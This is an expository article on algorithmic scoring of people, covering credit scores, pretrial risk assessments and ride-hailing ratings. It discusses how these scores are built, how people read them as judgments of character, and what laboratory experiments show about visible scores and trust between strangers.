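# Algorithmic scores of people: how they become judgments of character and change the behavior of those scored

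## What it means to score a person

An algorithmic score is a number or grade that a fixed rule or a trained model computes from records about a person. It ranks people by their estimated future conduct or by their past record. Lenders consult scores before granting loans, and judges consult them before releasing defendants to await trial. Ride-hailing companies may bar drivers and passengers whose ratings fall too low, some employers look at credit reports when they hire, and Chinese authorities rate conduct under the country's social credit system. Scoring is most widespread in American lending, where 90 percent of the top lenders use FICO scores, according to the company that produces them (FICO, 2026).

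A score is an estimate, but people often read a low one as a judgment of someone's character. Anyone who expects to be judged this way has a reason to try to improve their score. Whether the judgment is fair depends first on what went into the score.

### How a score is made

Credit scores are the best-documented case. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the procedure. A model builder starts with a sample of past accounts that resembles the accounts whose performance the lender wants to predict. For each account the builder needs the information that was on file at the start and the outcome that followed, typically 18 to 24 months later. Most people repay, so the hard part is finding enough failures. A traditional rule of thumb asks for at least 1,500 "bads", the trade's word for accounts that went wrong. (The others are "goods". Both words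 describe accounts, though they slide easily onto the account holders.)

The builder then turns the records into features. Credit utilization, the share of a credit limit that someone has already borrowed, might become three ranges: above 90 percent, between 50 and 90, and below 50. Credit records could yield hundreds of features, and a typical finished model keeps eight to fifteen. A statistical method, usually logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate goods from bads:

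$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the account stays good, each *x* records whether the person falls into a given range, and each *w* is the weight of that range. If the right-hand side is 1.73, the odds of repayment are about 5.7 to 1 and *p* is about 0.85. The builder converts the weights into points, checks the model on accounts that were not used to estimate the weights, and rescales the totals to a convenient range. The most common FICO score runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means lower risk.

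Because the points are added together, strength in one area offsets weakness in another. Two people can therefore get the same total for different reasons, one because of a late payment and the other because of a short credit history, and the total does not show the reason.

Each lender sets its own cut-off score, or its own table matching score ranges to interest rates, so an applicant with the same score at two banks can get a loan from one and be refused by the other.

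Someone also has to choose the outcome a score predicts, and that choice affects how risky people appear. FICO's score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any of their credit accounts. Among people who held both a personal loan and a credit card between 2024 and 2026, FICO found that 11.0 percent fell at least ninety days behind on the loan and 21.2 percent, about twice as many, on the card. Lenders also build scores for outcomes that have little to do with reliability. The sociologist Kiviat (2019) points out in *Credit Scoring in the United States* that a model of customer profitability can give a high score to someone who is likely to miss payments, because missed payments bring in penalty fees.

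### Credit, risk and reputation scores

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt, and most people encounter theirs when they borrow. According to Federal Reserve Board figures, in June 2007 borrowers with a FICO score of 760 or more paid an average of 5.99 percent interest on a thirty-year home loan of $300,000, while those who scored between 500 and 579 paid 9.56 percent.

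A risk score estimates the likelihood of some harm or failure. In many American counties, a judge deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial receives the results of a point system called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by APPR, which helps courts use the tool. The PSA estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a violent offense, based on how people with similar factors behaved. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings. The tool converts points for missed hearings and new arrests to separate scales from 1 to 6, and reports the estimate for violence as a flag that is either present or absent. Each locality draws up its own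 table matching scores to conditions of release, but the judge can decide otherwise.

A reputation score summarizes ratings or recorded conduct. After an Uber trip, driver and passenger can rate each other from one to five stars, and the driver's score is the average of the last 500 ratings, according to Uber's *How star ratings work*. This average describes past trips and involves no fitted model, but in practice it becomes a forecast when the company acts on it. Uber's *How ratings work* warns that riders and drivers with low ratings may lose access to the app, which makes sense only if past ratings indicate how future trips will go.

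### From character reports to statistics

Lenders openly judged character long before they had statistics. In the 1870s and 1880s American merchants, who no longer knew most of their customers, began to share lists of people who had not paid, and businessmen founded the first consumer credit bureaus. Bureau agents asked around about a person's debts, drinking, gambling and whatever else might bear on moral character, Kiviat writes. Department stores and mail-order firms employed credit managers, who interviewed applicants and noted their dress and bearing. Lenders had reason to consider honesty as well as income, since someone who can repay may still choose not to.

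Early numerical scores still partly judged applicants' character. In the 1930s, the Chicago mail-order house Spiegel and some other firms gave points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighborhood. The designers chose these traits partly because they saw them as signs of good character. In 1941, a doctoral student named David Durand analyzed loan records statistically and found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income, but lenders largely ignored his results.

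William Fair and Earl Isaac, two operations researchers who in 1956 founded the company now called FICO, made the commercial breakthrough. They wrote to fifty large lenders and got one reply. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) reconstructs what they delivered to that lender by 1958, a printed card with a table of points. For each question, a clerk looked up the applicant's answer on the card and wrote down the points, then added them up. The card used only addition because clerks in small-town loan offices had no calculators. The points came from two "snapshots" of each past borrower in the lender's paper files, one at application and one after the outcome was known. Management set the score an applicant had to reach.

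Credit managers disliked the idea of scoring applicants. The historian Josh Lauer told Webb-Orenstein (2017), in *Democratizing Credit*, that they thought it sounded like gambling odds and doubted that anyone could add up a person's creditworthiness. Computers and the law weakened their resistance. After Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, its implementing rules distinguished "statistically sound" methods from all others, and lenders adopted scoring partly to answer charges of discrimination. They had reason to expect such charges, since one point system from the early 1970s gave a white applicant 7 points for race, a Hispanic applicant 4 and a Black applicant none. By the end of the 1970s, lenders used scores in 20 to 30 percent of credit decisions. Scores based on credit bureau files alone, without income or occupation, appeared in the late 1980s and encouraged the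 view that a credit score captures how people behave and leaves out who they are.

Scoring kept a good part of that promise, since a statistical model treats identical records identically, which groups of credit managers never did. But as Lauer points out, applicants could once tell a credit manager that they had fallen ill or lost a job, and the score includes none of that context. Scoring also didn't remove character from the inputs as completely as the promise implied. CEME's *‘Creditworthy’ by Josh Lauer*, a review of Lauer's history of the industry, notes that early scoring used possessions such as a mortgage, a home telephone or a bank account as proxies for character. Lauer himself thinks creditworthiness is still a moral category. He told Webb-Orenstein that the public makes the moral judgments, not the bureaus. That seems right, and it means that a model builder who removes character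 from the inputs can't stop people from reading the score as a judgment of character.

### Fifteen in a hundred

According to the Federal Reserve Board, 15.8 percent of new loans made in the six months from October 2000 to people with FICO scores between 600 and 639 were in default by October 2002. The Board counted a payment ninety days late as a default.

On the day they apply, all 100 borrowers look the same to anyone who sees only the band. Two years later, 85 have repaid as agreed and 15 have not. The lender can charge all 100 a rate that covers 15 losses without knowing in advance who the 15 will be. But a landlord or an acquaintance who concludes "this person doesn't pay debts" is wrong about 85 of the 100. The band is still risky compared with scores of 720 or more, where only 1 percent of borrowers defaulted. A reader would be quickest to condemn borrowers who scored below 520, at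 the bottom of the table, but most of them did not default either; their default rate was 41 percent.

The same fact can also look better or worse depending on whether it is presented as a rate of success or failure. A Fresno County sheet on the Public Safety Assessment shows a score of 2 for new arrests next to a "success rate" of 85 percent. APPR recommends this kind of wording because, it argues, talking about risk reinforces the assumption that people will fail.

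The claim that each of the 100 borrowers has a 15 percent chance of default is hard to defend, because the figure depends on which facts the model uses. Suppose 50 of them have savings that would cover two months without pay, but the model ignores savings. If 5 of these 50 default and 10 of the other 50 do, a lender who knew about the savings would put the risk at 10 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second. The risk assigned to each borrower would change, though nothing about any borrower had. One person belongs to many groups with different default rates, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

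The statistician Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates the difficulty of assigning a risk to one person with the example of a man named Sam, who may die within a year. One can use the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the answer depends on which traits one picks, and it may ignore other things one knows about Sam. Adding more traits does not obviously help, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Checking forecasts against outcomes does not settle what one person's risk is either. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in about 15 percent of the cases given a 15 percent chance. If 15 of 100 borrowers default, a model that gave every borrower a 15 percent risk would be calibrated. A perfect forecaster who gave those 15 a risk of 100 percent and the other 85 a risk of zero would also be calibrated, yet would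 disagree with the model about every borrower.

Papers disagree about whether the reference class problem is a difficulty. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), a paper on fairness in scoring, objects that writers who move from a group's rate to one member's probability give no argument for the step. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that the reference class problem is not a problem. It troubles those who believe that each event has one true probability, but if a probability is only ever a model's prediction, there is no true figure to miss. The two positions have much the same implication for someone reading a credit score, which is that the 15 percent is a model's figure for a group. Dawid finds individual risk "highly problematic" as a concept but still thinks such group rates are extremely useful in practice.

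The delinquency rate for a given score also changes over time. FICO found that serious mortgage delinquency among people who scored below 620 was slightly higher in the year to April 2026 than in the year before, while serious credit card delinquency fell in every score band.

### How people's responses return to the data

A score begins to affect a person when someone reads it, forms a view of the person, and treats them accordingly, for example by charging a higher interest rate or refusing a lease. The person responds by paying down debt, giving up on applying, or finding out what changes the score. These responses show up in the records that modelers use to build the next version of the score, which in credit they typically re-estimate every couple of years. A prediction can therefore change what it predicts, an effect researchers call performative prediction.

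The loop can run without any effort on the person's part. A worker loses a job, misses some card payments and drops into a lower band. Car insurers, landlords and utility companies also consult credit data, which the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls off-label use, so the worker may face more expensive insurance and a larger deposit on a flat. Both make the next card payment harder. In *Seeing like a market*, the sociologists Fourcade and Healy (2017) follow Rona-Tas in arguing that such uses feed back into later scores. They add that people come to experience the resulting positions as morally deserved. A model built to predict default may also be ineffective for other purposes, as the Federal Reserve Board warned, which makes the insurer's or the landlord's reading less reliable than the lender's.

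People who try to raise a score can do it in two ways. Improvement changes the quality that the score is meant to measure. A borrower who pays off a card for good, for example, is then less likely to default. Gaming raises the score without changing that quality. Lenders generally report to the bureaus once a month, so a borrower might pay down a card the day before the report and borrow the money back the day after. Both borrowers' files can show the same low balance on the reporting date, and a model that uses only the balance will score them the same. If enough people from a riskier band game their way into the 15-in-100 band, its default rate will climb, and the lender will eventually charge everyone in it more.

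When Congress debated in 2000 whether consumers should see their scores, Fair Isaac warned that people who knew the formula would game it, making the score less predictive. Legislators answered that people should be able to see and improve their scores, and by 2003 Congress had required disclosure. Some people try to raise their scores in ways that don't work. In a July 2026 survey for FICO, 55 percent of American adults wrongly believed that carrying a small card balance helps a credit score, a mistake that can cost them interest.

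Whether someone who raises their score has improved or gamed it depends on what the score is meant to measure, and designers do not always make that clear. Uber's *Understand and improve your driver rating* advises drivers to keep the car clean, confirm the route, and offer extras like water, snacks or phone chargers. Uber says its ratings help with both comfort and safety. Water makes the ride more comfortable but the driving no safer, so raising a rating by offering it is improvement if the rating measures comfort but gaming if it measures safety.

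## How a risk estimate becomes a judgment of character

A landlord sees an applicant's low credit score and decides that the applicant is irresponsible. Suppose the score is low because of two missed card payments. To reach that judgment, the landlord has to assume that the applicant chose not to pay, though the applicant may have lost a job. The landlord also has to assume that the choice reflects a lasting trait, though people sometimes make a bad choice only once. Finally, the landlord has to assume that the trait extends to other parts of life, so that someone careless with a credit card will also be careless with the flat.

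If people who missed payments in the past tend to miss them in the future, a lender can price a loan without knowing why. A landlord who takes an applicant's low credit score as a sign of irresponsibility is making a dispositional inference, explaining an outcome by a person's lasting traits when circumstances may have caused it. If the landlord then concludes that the applicant is a bad person, he has moralized the score. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat 2021) quotes a survey respondent who came close to moralizing credit, reasoning that a person who is responsible with it is "more likely to be a responsible driver".

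### Scores as a form of capital

Fourcade and Healy have a theory of why people make these assumptions so readily. They start from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of capital, which is anything that gives its holder an advantage over others, including taste and connections as well as money. They add a kind called übercapital or eigencapital, which comes from a person's digital records, as measured by scoring and ranking methods. People with a lot of it get better prices, better service and more considerate treatment. Others also take it as a sign of a person's worth, as when an employer reads a credit report to find out whether an applicant is trustworthy.

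They argue that a score takes on moral meaning because it seems to record only what someone did, and people tend to assume that whatever someone did, they chose to do. The score then looks like a list of good and bad choices, and so like a measure of character. This overlooks luck. A borrower who misses a payment through misfortune seems to have chosen badly, and one whose parents cover the bill seems to have chosen well. As a result, they write, "Everyone seems to get what they deserve." They think this makes unequal treatment harder to challenge politically than the old stereotypes were, because the reason for it appears to lie within the individual.

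People with high scores have good reason to like the idea that scores reflect character. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Classification Situations*, point out that the main "virtue" of very high earners in a scoring model is that they rarely have trouble making payments. Lenders compete for them, and companies give them gold or platinum status, which they can easily take as a reward for prudence. In their 2024 book, *The Ordinal Society*, Fourcade and Healy extend the argument from credit to social life in general. They write that people these systems rate highly tend to feel that what is convenient for them is also morally right. Everyone else may get harsher treatment that is "no less moralized".

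It is less clear that people at the bottom think they deserve to be there. Fourcade and Healy cite 2010 focus groups with users of payday loans (small, short-term loans at very high interest). Black users often defended the lenders as fair, or at least as useful when nobody else would lend. White users thought they had fallen unfairly into a system not meant for them, and likened borrowing from it to slavery. Fourcade and Healy trace the difference to banks' long history of turning Black borrowers away. If they are right, acceptance depends more on what people have learned to expect from banks than on a belief that they deserve their place. Kiviat also notes that people often think they are more creditworthy than their scores suggest, but they still work to improve them.

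Chorev (2025), in *The digitalizing process*, doubts that anyone is building a single ranking of people, since a credit card company and a university want to know different things. Fourcade and Healy replied that they expect no such ranking, and that one credit score represents eigencapital about as poorly as one diploma represents cultural capital. Their account of moral judgment does not require a universal score, only that people carry particular scores from one setting into another.

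*Every Relevant Detail*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, asks what is wrong with ranking people. Unequal results are not always unjust. Some people are more sought after as romantic partners than others, for example, and the reviewer hesitates to say that anyone has a right to be equally desired. A ranking that recreates racial inequality may be unjust, but for the same reasons it would be without computers. Ranking people does not require judging their character. A lender could rank borrowers accurately, and charge them accordingly, while everyone involved understood that many of the low scores came from bad luck.

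In Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues' *Comment and Reply* (2025), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker suggests why people might see a risk score as a judgment of character. He argues that sorting by category treats people according to who they are, while scoring treats them according to what they do, so a low score looks like a poor performance. Fourcade and Healy reply that the same data can usually take either form, and that what matters most is whether the data seem to be about behavior. Their example is a table of people in car accidents, sorted by sex, location and seat belt use, which an analyst can present as eight groups with different injury rates or as a formula that gives each person a risk score.

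Their table also shows how badly a score can mislead someone who reads it as a measure of conduct. Of 11,193 urban men who were not wearing a seat belt, 812 were injured, or about 7 percent, compared with 757 of 6,891 rural women who were wearing one, or about 11 percent. A score based on these figures would rate the women as being at higher risk of injury, even though they wore seat belts and the men did not.

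### Hiring without a score

Fourcade and Healy described a tendency, and said in 2017 that they did not know whether it would be fully realized. Some of the best evidence on how people read credit records comes from hiring. Credit bureaus have sold their files to employers for more than a century, and in the 2010s about half of American employers checked the credit history of at least some applicants. This is an extreme case of off-label use, because lenders have statistical models that relate a credit record to default, but employers have nothing similar for theft or poor work. Employers get the credit report, a long document that lists accounts, debts and court judgments, but not the score.

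For *The art of deciding with data*, Kiviat (2019) interviewed 57 hiring professionals about how they use credit reports to make decisions. Their standards varied widely. According to *How Do Employers Use Credit Reports in Hiring Decisions*, Kiviat's Scholars Strategy Network brief on the same interviews, some counted the debts sent to collectors, while others looked at the total amount overdue. Some worried about unpaid child support, several overdue phone bills, or old addresses that did not match the résumé. A few had rules, such as rejecting anyone with more than three accounts in collection, but many of them made exceptions.

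Kiviat's *An inside view of credit checks in hiring* reports that most of the employers studied thought credit history sheds light on moral character, but most also thought that people sometimes have bad credit through no fault of their own. So they guessed at the reason from the report, and often called the applicant to ask. Most were willing to overlook debts that came from job loss, divorce or illness. But applicants had to know to bring up these circumstances, and had to sound sorry. Some applicants were turned down because they did not seem genuine enough.

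Whether a story worked also depended on who heard it. One woman saw an unpaid card from Best Buy, an electronics chain, as a sign of frivolous spending. A man was more lenient because the purchase might have broken, and he thought nobody should have to pay for defective goods. Several interviewees admitted they were more forgiving of student debt like their own or their children's. One headhunter put forward two candidates despite credit problems from a divorce and a mistaken foreclosure, but a wealthy executive rejected them both.

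Employers who expected someone to inspect their paperwork gave candidates less room to explain their debts. One company overlooked medical debt, but only if the credit report labeled it as medical. A candidate who had paid medical bills with credit cards and then fallen behind on the cards did not get the job, because the report showed card debt.

Interviews are imperfect evidence, since Kiviat did not observe the applicants and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. But their accounts fit a figure from a trade group for human resources managers, which reports that 80 percent of employers that use credit reports sometimes hire people with bad credit. Few of them, then, treat the report as final. Some employers also wanted a paper trail to show regulators, investors and customers that they had hired carefully, in case an employee later stole. They could want this without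 believing that debt reveals anything about character.

### Which debts, and whose

Experiments can show how much the type of debt changes people's judgment, which interviews can't. In *Marred By Bad Credit*, Kiviat and O'Brien (2016) asked 1,625 respondents to judge a person described in a short text. The descriptions varied in whether the person had unpaid medical debt, unpaid credit card debt or none, and in how the person explained the missed payments. Respondents rated qualities such as honesty, trustworthiness and morality. They also said how willing they would be to deal with the person, for example by lending them money, renting them an apartment, recommending them for a job or starting a business with them.

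In the preliminary results, respondents thought worst of people with card debt, better of people with medical debt, and best of people with no unpaid debt. Their willingness to do business followed the same order. They also rated the card debtor as less honest and less moral than the medical debtor. Concern about repayment would not explain those ratings, though it might lead someone to prefer the medical debtor if they thought illness was less likely to recur than overspending. Medical debt still counted against people, even though illness is the standard example of blameless misfortune, so a good reason for owing money seems to have reduced the penalty without removing it.

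Kiviat and O'Brien also asked respondents how likely they would be to let the person watch their children or to recommend the person as a date for a friend. Neither kind of debt made a statistically significant difference to the answers. If respondents had concluded that the debtor was a bad person, they should have hesitated most over childcare, so they seem to have inferred something narrower, such as unreliability in business. These were early results, and there may still be an effect too small to reach statistical significance.

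O'Brien and Kiviat later ran an experiment with 1,050 hiring professionals, published in 2018 as *Disparate Impact?*. A bad credit report in an applicant's file made the respondents less likely to hire women relative to men. It also lowered the starting salary they recommended for Black applicants relative to white ones. This suggests that the respondents were not judging the late payments alone. The interviews suggest that people find it easier to imagine a forgivable story for some applicants than for others, which may explain the differences. But the experiment did not measure the respondents' reasons, and this explanation does not account for why the effect appeared in hiring for women and in pay for Black applicants.

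An employer who applied one rule to everyone would not avoid the problem. In simulations reported by the Association for Psychological Science in *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring*, selection by credit score disproportionately hurt Black applicants, whatever other criteria the employer used. Banning credit checks may not help either. The economists Bartik and Nelson compared workers covered by such bans with workers who were not. According to their abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, the bans reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work by 7 to 16 log points, or roughly 7 to 15 percent. One possible reason is that applicants with good credit lose that advantage when employers can't see their reports and rely on cruder guesses instead.

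### Car insurance and blameless drivers

American car insurers use credit scores to predict who will file a claim, and charge people with low scores more. Many legislators objected. Kiviat examined the dispute in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), drawing on thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. Insurers relied on actuarial fairness, the principle that it is fair to use a fact about customers to set prices if it predicts their claims. This did not satisfy the legislators, who wanted to know why credit predicts claims and whether the people who would pay more had done anything wrong.

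Legislators asked for exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", so that a customer whose credit suffered after the death of a spouse or child, for example, would not have to pay more for insurance. Kiviat calls this de-commensuration. A score puts a widow and a spendthrift on the same scale, and the legislators wanted to separate them again. In effect, they wanted insurers to consider the kind of explanation that hiring professionals asked for when they called applicants.

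The legislators were still moralizing when they refused to treat a low score as proof that someone deserved to pay more, so their refusal is not the counterexample to Fourcade and Healy's theory that it first appears to be. They objected because the score mixed people who had bad credit through irresponsibility with people who had it through no fault of their own, and an exception for the second group leaves the irresponsible paying more. When statistics failed to persuade the legislators, industry representatives adapted by repeatedly telling them that credit scores are a sign of personal responsibility, and that this is why the scores predict claims. Kiviat notes that by 2019 companies had avoided major regulation of such uses.

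The Society Pages notes that exceptions of this kind protect only people whom legislators regard as good. A driver who ran up credit card debt at twenty-two gets no exception, however carefully they drive now.

### When people think a prediction is fair

In February 2019 Kiviat surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults about such predictions. Each respondent read about a car insurer that wanted to predict claims and a lender that wanted to predict missed repayments, and rated how fair it would be for each company to use each of 16 kinds of personal data. Kiviat told them that, according to the company's statistical analysis, every kind helped to predict the outcome.

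Survey respondents did not think it was fair to use data just because the data were predictive. Sixty-eight percent thought it fair for a lender to use a credit report or score, but only 36 percent thought it fair for a car insurer to do so. Seventy-five percent approved of insurers using speeding tickets, but only 33 percent approved of lenders using them.

Respondents who thought a use of data was fair usually said that the data was related to the outcome. When the two were closely related, they could explain the connection without referring to character. One wrote that someone who does not pay other bills probably won't pay off a loan either. When the connection was more distant, respondents were more likely to explain it with a character trait. One said the number of past addresses was relevant to a loan because it shows whether a person is "stable". Others used words like reckless, transient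 and trustworthy.

This helps to explain why off-label use and moralization go together. The further a score's use is from its original purpose, the more its users need a claim about character to justify it. A lender can justify looking at past loans by saying that people who repaid before will probably repay again. A car insurer who uses the same loan records has to explain what they have to do with driving, and the obvious explanation is that responsible people drive responsibly.

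Respondents who thought a use of data was unfair mostly complained that it lumped together people who were morally different. Half thought it fair for an insurer to track hard braking and sharp turns, but only about 30 percent thought it fair to track when or where people drive. On driving at night, one wrote: "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Lenders' use of past addresses split respondents almost evenly, with 36 percent calling it fair and 37 percent unfair, because people move to escape debts but also to take better jobs. One respondent who had moved often when young said they had never failed to repay a loan.

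The survey also counts against part of Fourcade and Healy's argument. Respondents rated it about as unfair to use web browsing, social media activity and grocery purchases as to use race and sex, even though the first three record things people do, apparently by choice. If respondents had treated all recorded behavior as choice, and all choice as a basis for what people deserve, they should have found these data fair to use. They seem to have held people responsible for behavior only when they could see how it related to the outcome.

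### The number or the story

Most of this evidence suggests that people base moral judgments more on the story behind a score than on the number. The hiring professionals judged character from the report and what the applicant told them, without seeing a score. The respondents in the debt experiment judged people by what they owed money for. The legislators accepted or rejected the same low score depending on how the driver came to have it.

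Lenders, who do see scores, sometimes behave similarly. Kiviat describes Moulton's research at banks, credit unions and community development organizations, where lenders often tried to get the story behind a score, especially a middling or low one. They took punctuality and politeness as signs of character. Moulton concluded that bad numbers look less risky when they belong to "good people".

Still, a score affects how people explain someone's record, because it leaves out the circumstances. In hiring, applicants usually had to supply these themselves, and one who did not think to mention a divorce depended on the employer to guess it. People who sell scores sometimes offer less generous explanations. Kiviat cites credit scoring executives who argued that a person with worse grades takes financial obligations less seriously, or that someone who cancels a prepaid phone may be trying to disappear.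 When a company sets a price by score alone, nobody asks the customer for another explanation.

It is harder to tell from these studies how harshly people judge a low score when they know nothing about what led to it, because almost everyone in them knew the type of debt or had a credit report or an explanation. Experiments that show people a stranger's randomly assigned score can test the effect of the number more directly.

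## What visible scores do to trust between strangers

Researchers test how a score affects people who don't know the reasons behind it by showing them a stranger's score and having them play a game for money. Most experiments use one of two games. In the trust game, a sender receives some money, say €10, and decides how much to pass to a stranger, the receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. A sender who passes on all €10 ends up with €15 if the receiver splits the money evenly, and with nothing if the receiver keeps it. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

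The public goods game usually has four players, who each decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot, for example by three, and divides it equally among the four, whether or not they contributed. A dollar put into the pot becomes three, but the player who contributed it gets back only 75 cents. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, yet each player earns more by keeping their money. Contributions usually start higher than self-interest would predict and then fall quickly over repeated rounds, as Milinski (2016) notes in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*.

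### Grades given at random

The most direct test is *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* (Genevsky, 2025), which reports three experiments whose plans Genevsky registered in advance. In the first, 1,116 online participants answered questions about their education, finances, social status and moral behavior. Some then received a "social credit" grade of A, B or C, supposedly based on their answers but actually assigned at random. Genevsky had written the questions so that most answers fell in the middle of the scale, which made any grade believable.

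Participants played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with new partners each time and a 50-cent bonus at stake. They did not learn the results until the end. In the graded rounds, they saw their own grade and their partners' grades.

People contributed slightly less when they could see grades. Genevsky estimates the drop at 1.83, presumably in cents. The share of contributions that were zero hardly changed, so people seem to have reduced their contributions rather than stopped contributing. Players with high grades gave the least, and those with an A or a B gave less than players who saw no grades. Contributions also depended heavily on partners' grades. People gave less when their partners had lower grades, and this effect was strongest among players with an A.

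This comparison follows players who played the ungraded rounds first, so contributions might have fallen simply because people had been playing for longer. Genevsky therefore also compared each participant's first set of rounds, which some had played with grades and others without, and found the same pattern. This largely answers the objection for this experiment.

The second experiment has no such check. Its 773 students played the trust game for credits they could later use to get out of a tedious puzzle. Each student first made one decision as a sender without seeing a grade, then two for each partner grade (A, B and C). On average, they sent 0.17 fewer credits out of ten when they saw grades. This is weak evidence that grades reduce trust overall, because the drop is less than 2 percent of the stake and is measured against a single opening round.

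The evidence that grades change who gets trusted is much stronger. Senders gave more to partners with higher grades, and again the difference was largest among senders with an A. When the students played as receivers, they returned more to senders with higher grades, even after Genevsky accounted for how much each sender had passed on. Each step up in grade brought a sender about 0.38 more credits, so a sender with a C could expect about three quarters of a credit less than a sender with an A who had passed on the same amount.

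When a receiver gives less to someone with a C, it looks more like a judgment about what that person deserves than like caution. A sender who sees a C may worry about losing the money, but a receiver has already been paid and risks nothing by being fair.

### Generous players with low grades

In Genevsky's third experiment, 557 students saw how much each player had supposedly contributed in an earlier public goods game, from nothing to $10, along with the player's grade. They then rated the players on seven-point scales, including how trustworthy they were and whether each was "a good person".

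Grades affected both ratings even though raters could see how the players had behaved. Genevsky estimated that players who contributed nothing were rated about 0.7 points higher on "good person" with an A than with a C, and players who contributed the full $10 about 1.2 points higher. For trustworthiness, the gap was about half a point for those who contributed nothing and 1.3 points for those who contributed $10. So people with a C got less credit for being generous than people with an A.

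They still got a good deal of credit. Going from nothing to $10 raised the "good person" rating by between two and three points, more than any difference in grade did. An article from the Rotterdam School of Management, where Genevsky works, claims that scores "override direct experience", which is stronger than these figures support. The students considered both the grade and the conduct, though they could have ignored the grade.

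These judgments were broader than those in Kiviat and O'Brien's debt experiment, where respondents seemed to infer mainly that a debtor was unreliable in business. The students in Genevsky's study also rated people with low grades as less warm and less authentic. But they had some reason to, because the grade was described as reflecting moral behavior as well as finances and status. A credit score has no such description, so its effect may be weaker because people have to infer the moral meaning themselves.

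The participants were online workers and students, who don't represent the general population, and the stakes were small. More importantly, nothing a player did could change a grade. This let Genevsky isolate the effect of the label, but it meant the study couldn't test the main argument for scoring people, which is that they will behave better if their record follows them.

### A score that follows conduct

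Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024), in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, tested a score that people could lose by behaving badly. In a Munich laboratory, they put 148 participants, mostly university students, in groups of four. In each round, group members paired off at random and played a trust game in which the money sent doubled. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing.

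Everyone began with 1,000 points and a standing of A, on a scale that ran down to E. Receivers lost points if they returned too little to leave both players equally well off. Someone who received 20 units and kept them all lost 38 points. Nobody could win points back. Senders could look up the receiver's standing before deciding how much to send.

Participants in the transparent version knew their own points and how many points each standing required, while those in the opaque version knew only their standing. A third set of groups had no scores, and a player who behaved unfairly got only a reminder to treat others fairly.

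| | Reminders only | Opaque score | Transparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Average share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Average earnings gap within a group, in units per round | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

The transparent score raised both trust and trustworthiness. It also raised earnings, because each unit sent added one unit to the pair's combined earnings. Loefflad and colleagues report average earnings of 14.95 units per round, compared with 13.14 in the groups that had only reminders, though the amounts sent imply a figure closer to 14. The opaque score made receivers return more but did not make senders more trusting.

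Senders penalized low scorers more in the transparent groups. There, senders who looked up a partner's standing sent 2.8 units less to someone with a B than to someone with an A, and 6.7 units less to someone with a C. In the opaque groups, the differences were 2.0 and 3.5 units. Loefflad and colleagues think people who understood what a low standing meant felt more confident acting on it. In the transparent groups, senders treated partners with a D about as badly as those with a C, so someone who had fallen to C would lose little more by behaving worse.

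Most people in the transparent groups still had an A at the end, while a third of those in the opaque groups had a D or an E. Part of that difference may be due to chance. The die happened to end the transparent sessions sooner, after at most about 18 rounds, while some opaque sessions ran to about 35. Points could only go down, so longer sessions left more people with low grades. The difference in trust is harder to explain by session length, because the amounts sent changed little from round to round.

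A small experiment suggests that a score can make people more trusting even when they don't know how it is calculated. In *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019) had 30 people play repeated trust games in groups of six. In one version, players saw a score between 0 and 1 for each partner. They knew it was based on the partner's past behavior, but not how the computer worked it out. Senders sent nothing in 33.3 percent of rounds when they had no information about their partners, and in 13.6 percent when they saw the score. Receivers who had been sent something kept it all 36.8 percent of the time without the score and 8.3 percent with it.

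Ignat and colleagues found that a made-up name such as "Mr. Black" worked as well as the score, and that showing both worked no better than showing one. The score summarized how a partner had behaved toward that player, so it probably served as a memory aid. With either one, players could tell who had treated them well, which they couldn't do when every partner was anonymous. Loefflad and colleagues compared their scores with reminders to be fair. Those reminders may already have encouraged some trust, which could explain why the opaque score appeared to add so little.

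### Pairs and groups

Well before these experiments, laboratory studies had shown that reputation can encourage people to help strangers. Milinski describes one that he ran with Wedekind, in which 80 Swiss students, in groups of ten, could each pay 2 francs to give another player 4. The rules prevented recipients from returning the favor. Donors could see how often the other player had helped in earlier rounds, and in seven of the eight groups the players who received money had better records, on average, than those who did not. People who helped strangers could therefore expect help from other strangers, a pattern known as indirect reciprocity.

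The same result is harder to get when people have to cooperate as a group. In *Groups and scores*, Duca and Nax (2018) had 192 people play a public goods game in which each player either contributed or did not. A computer reshuffled them into new groups of four every round. Under one rule, players who contributed got a score of 1 and the others got 0, and their next group could see it. Under another, all four members shared a score based on how many had contributed. In another version, players rated their group with stars. Cooperation declined steadily under every rule, about as fast as it did without scores.

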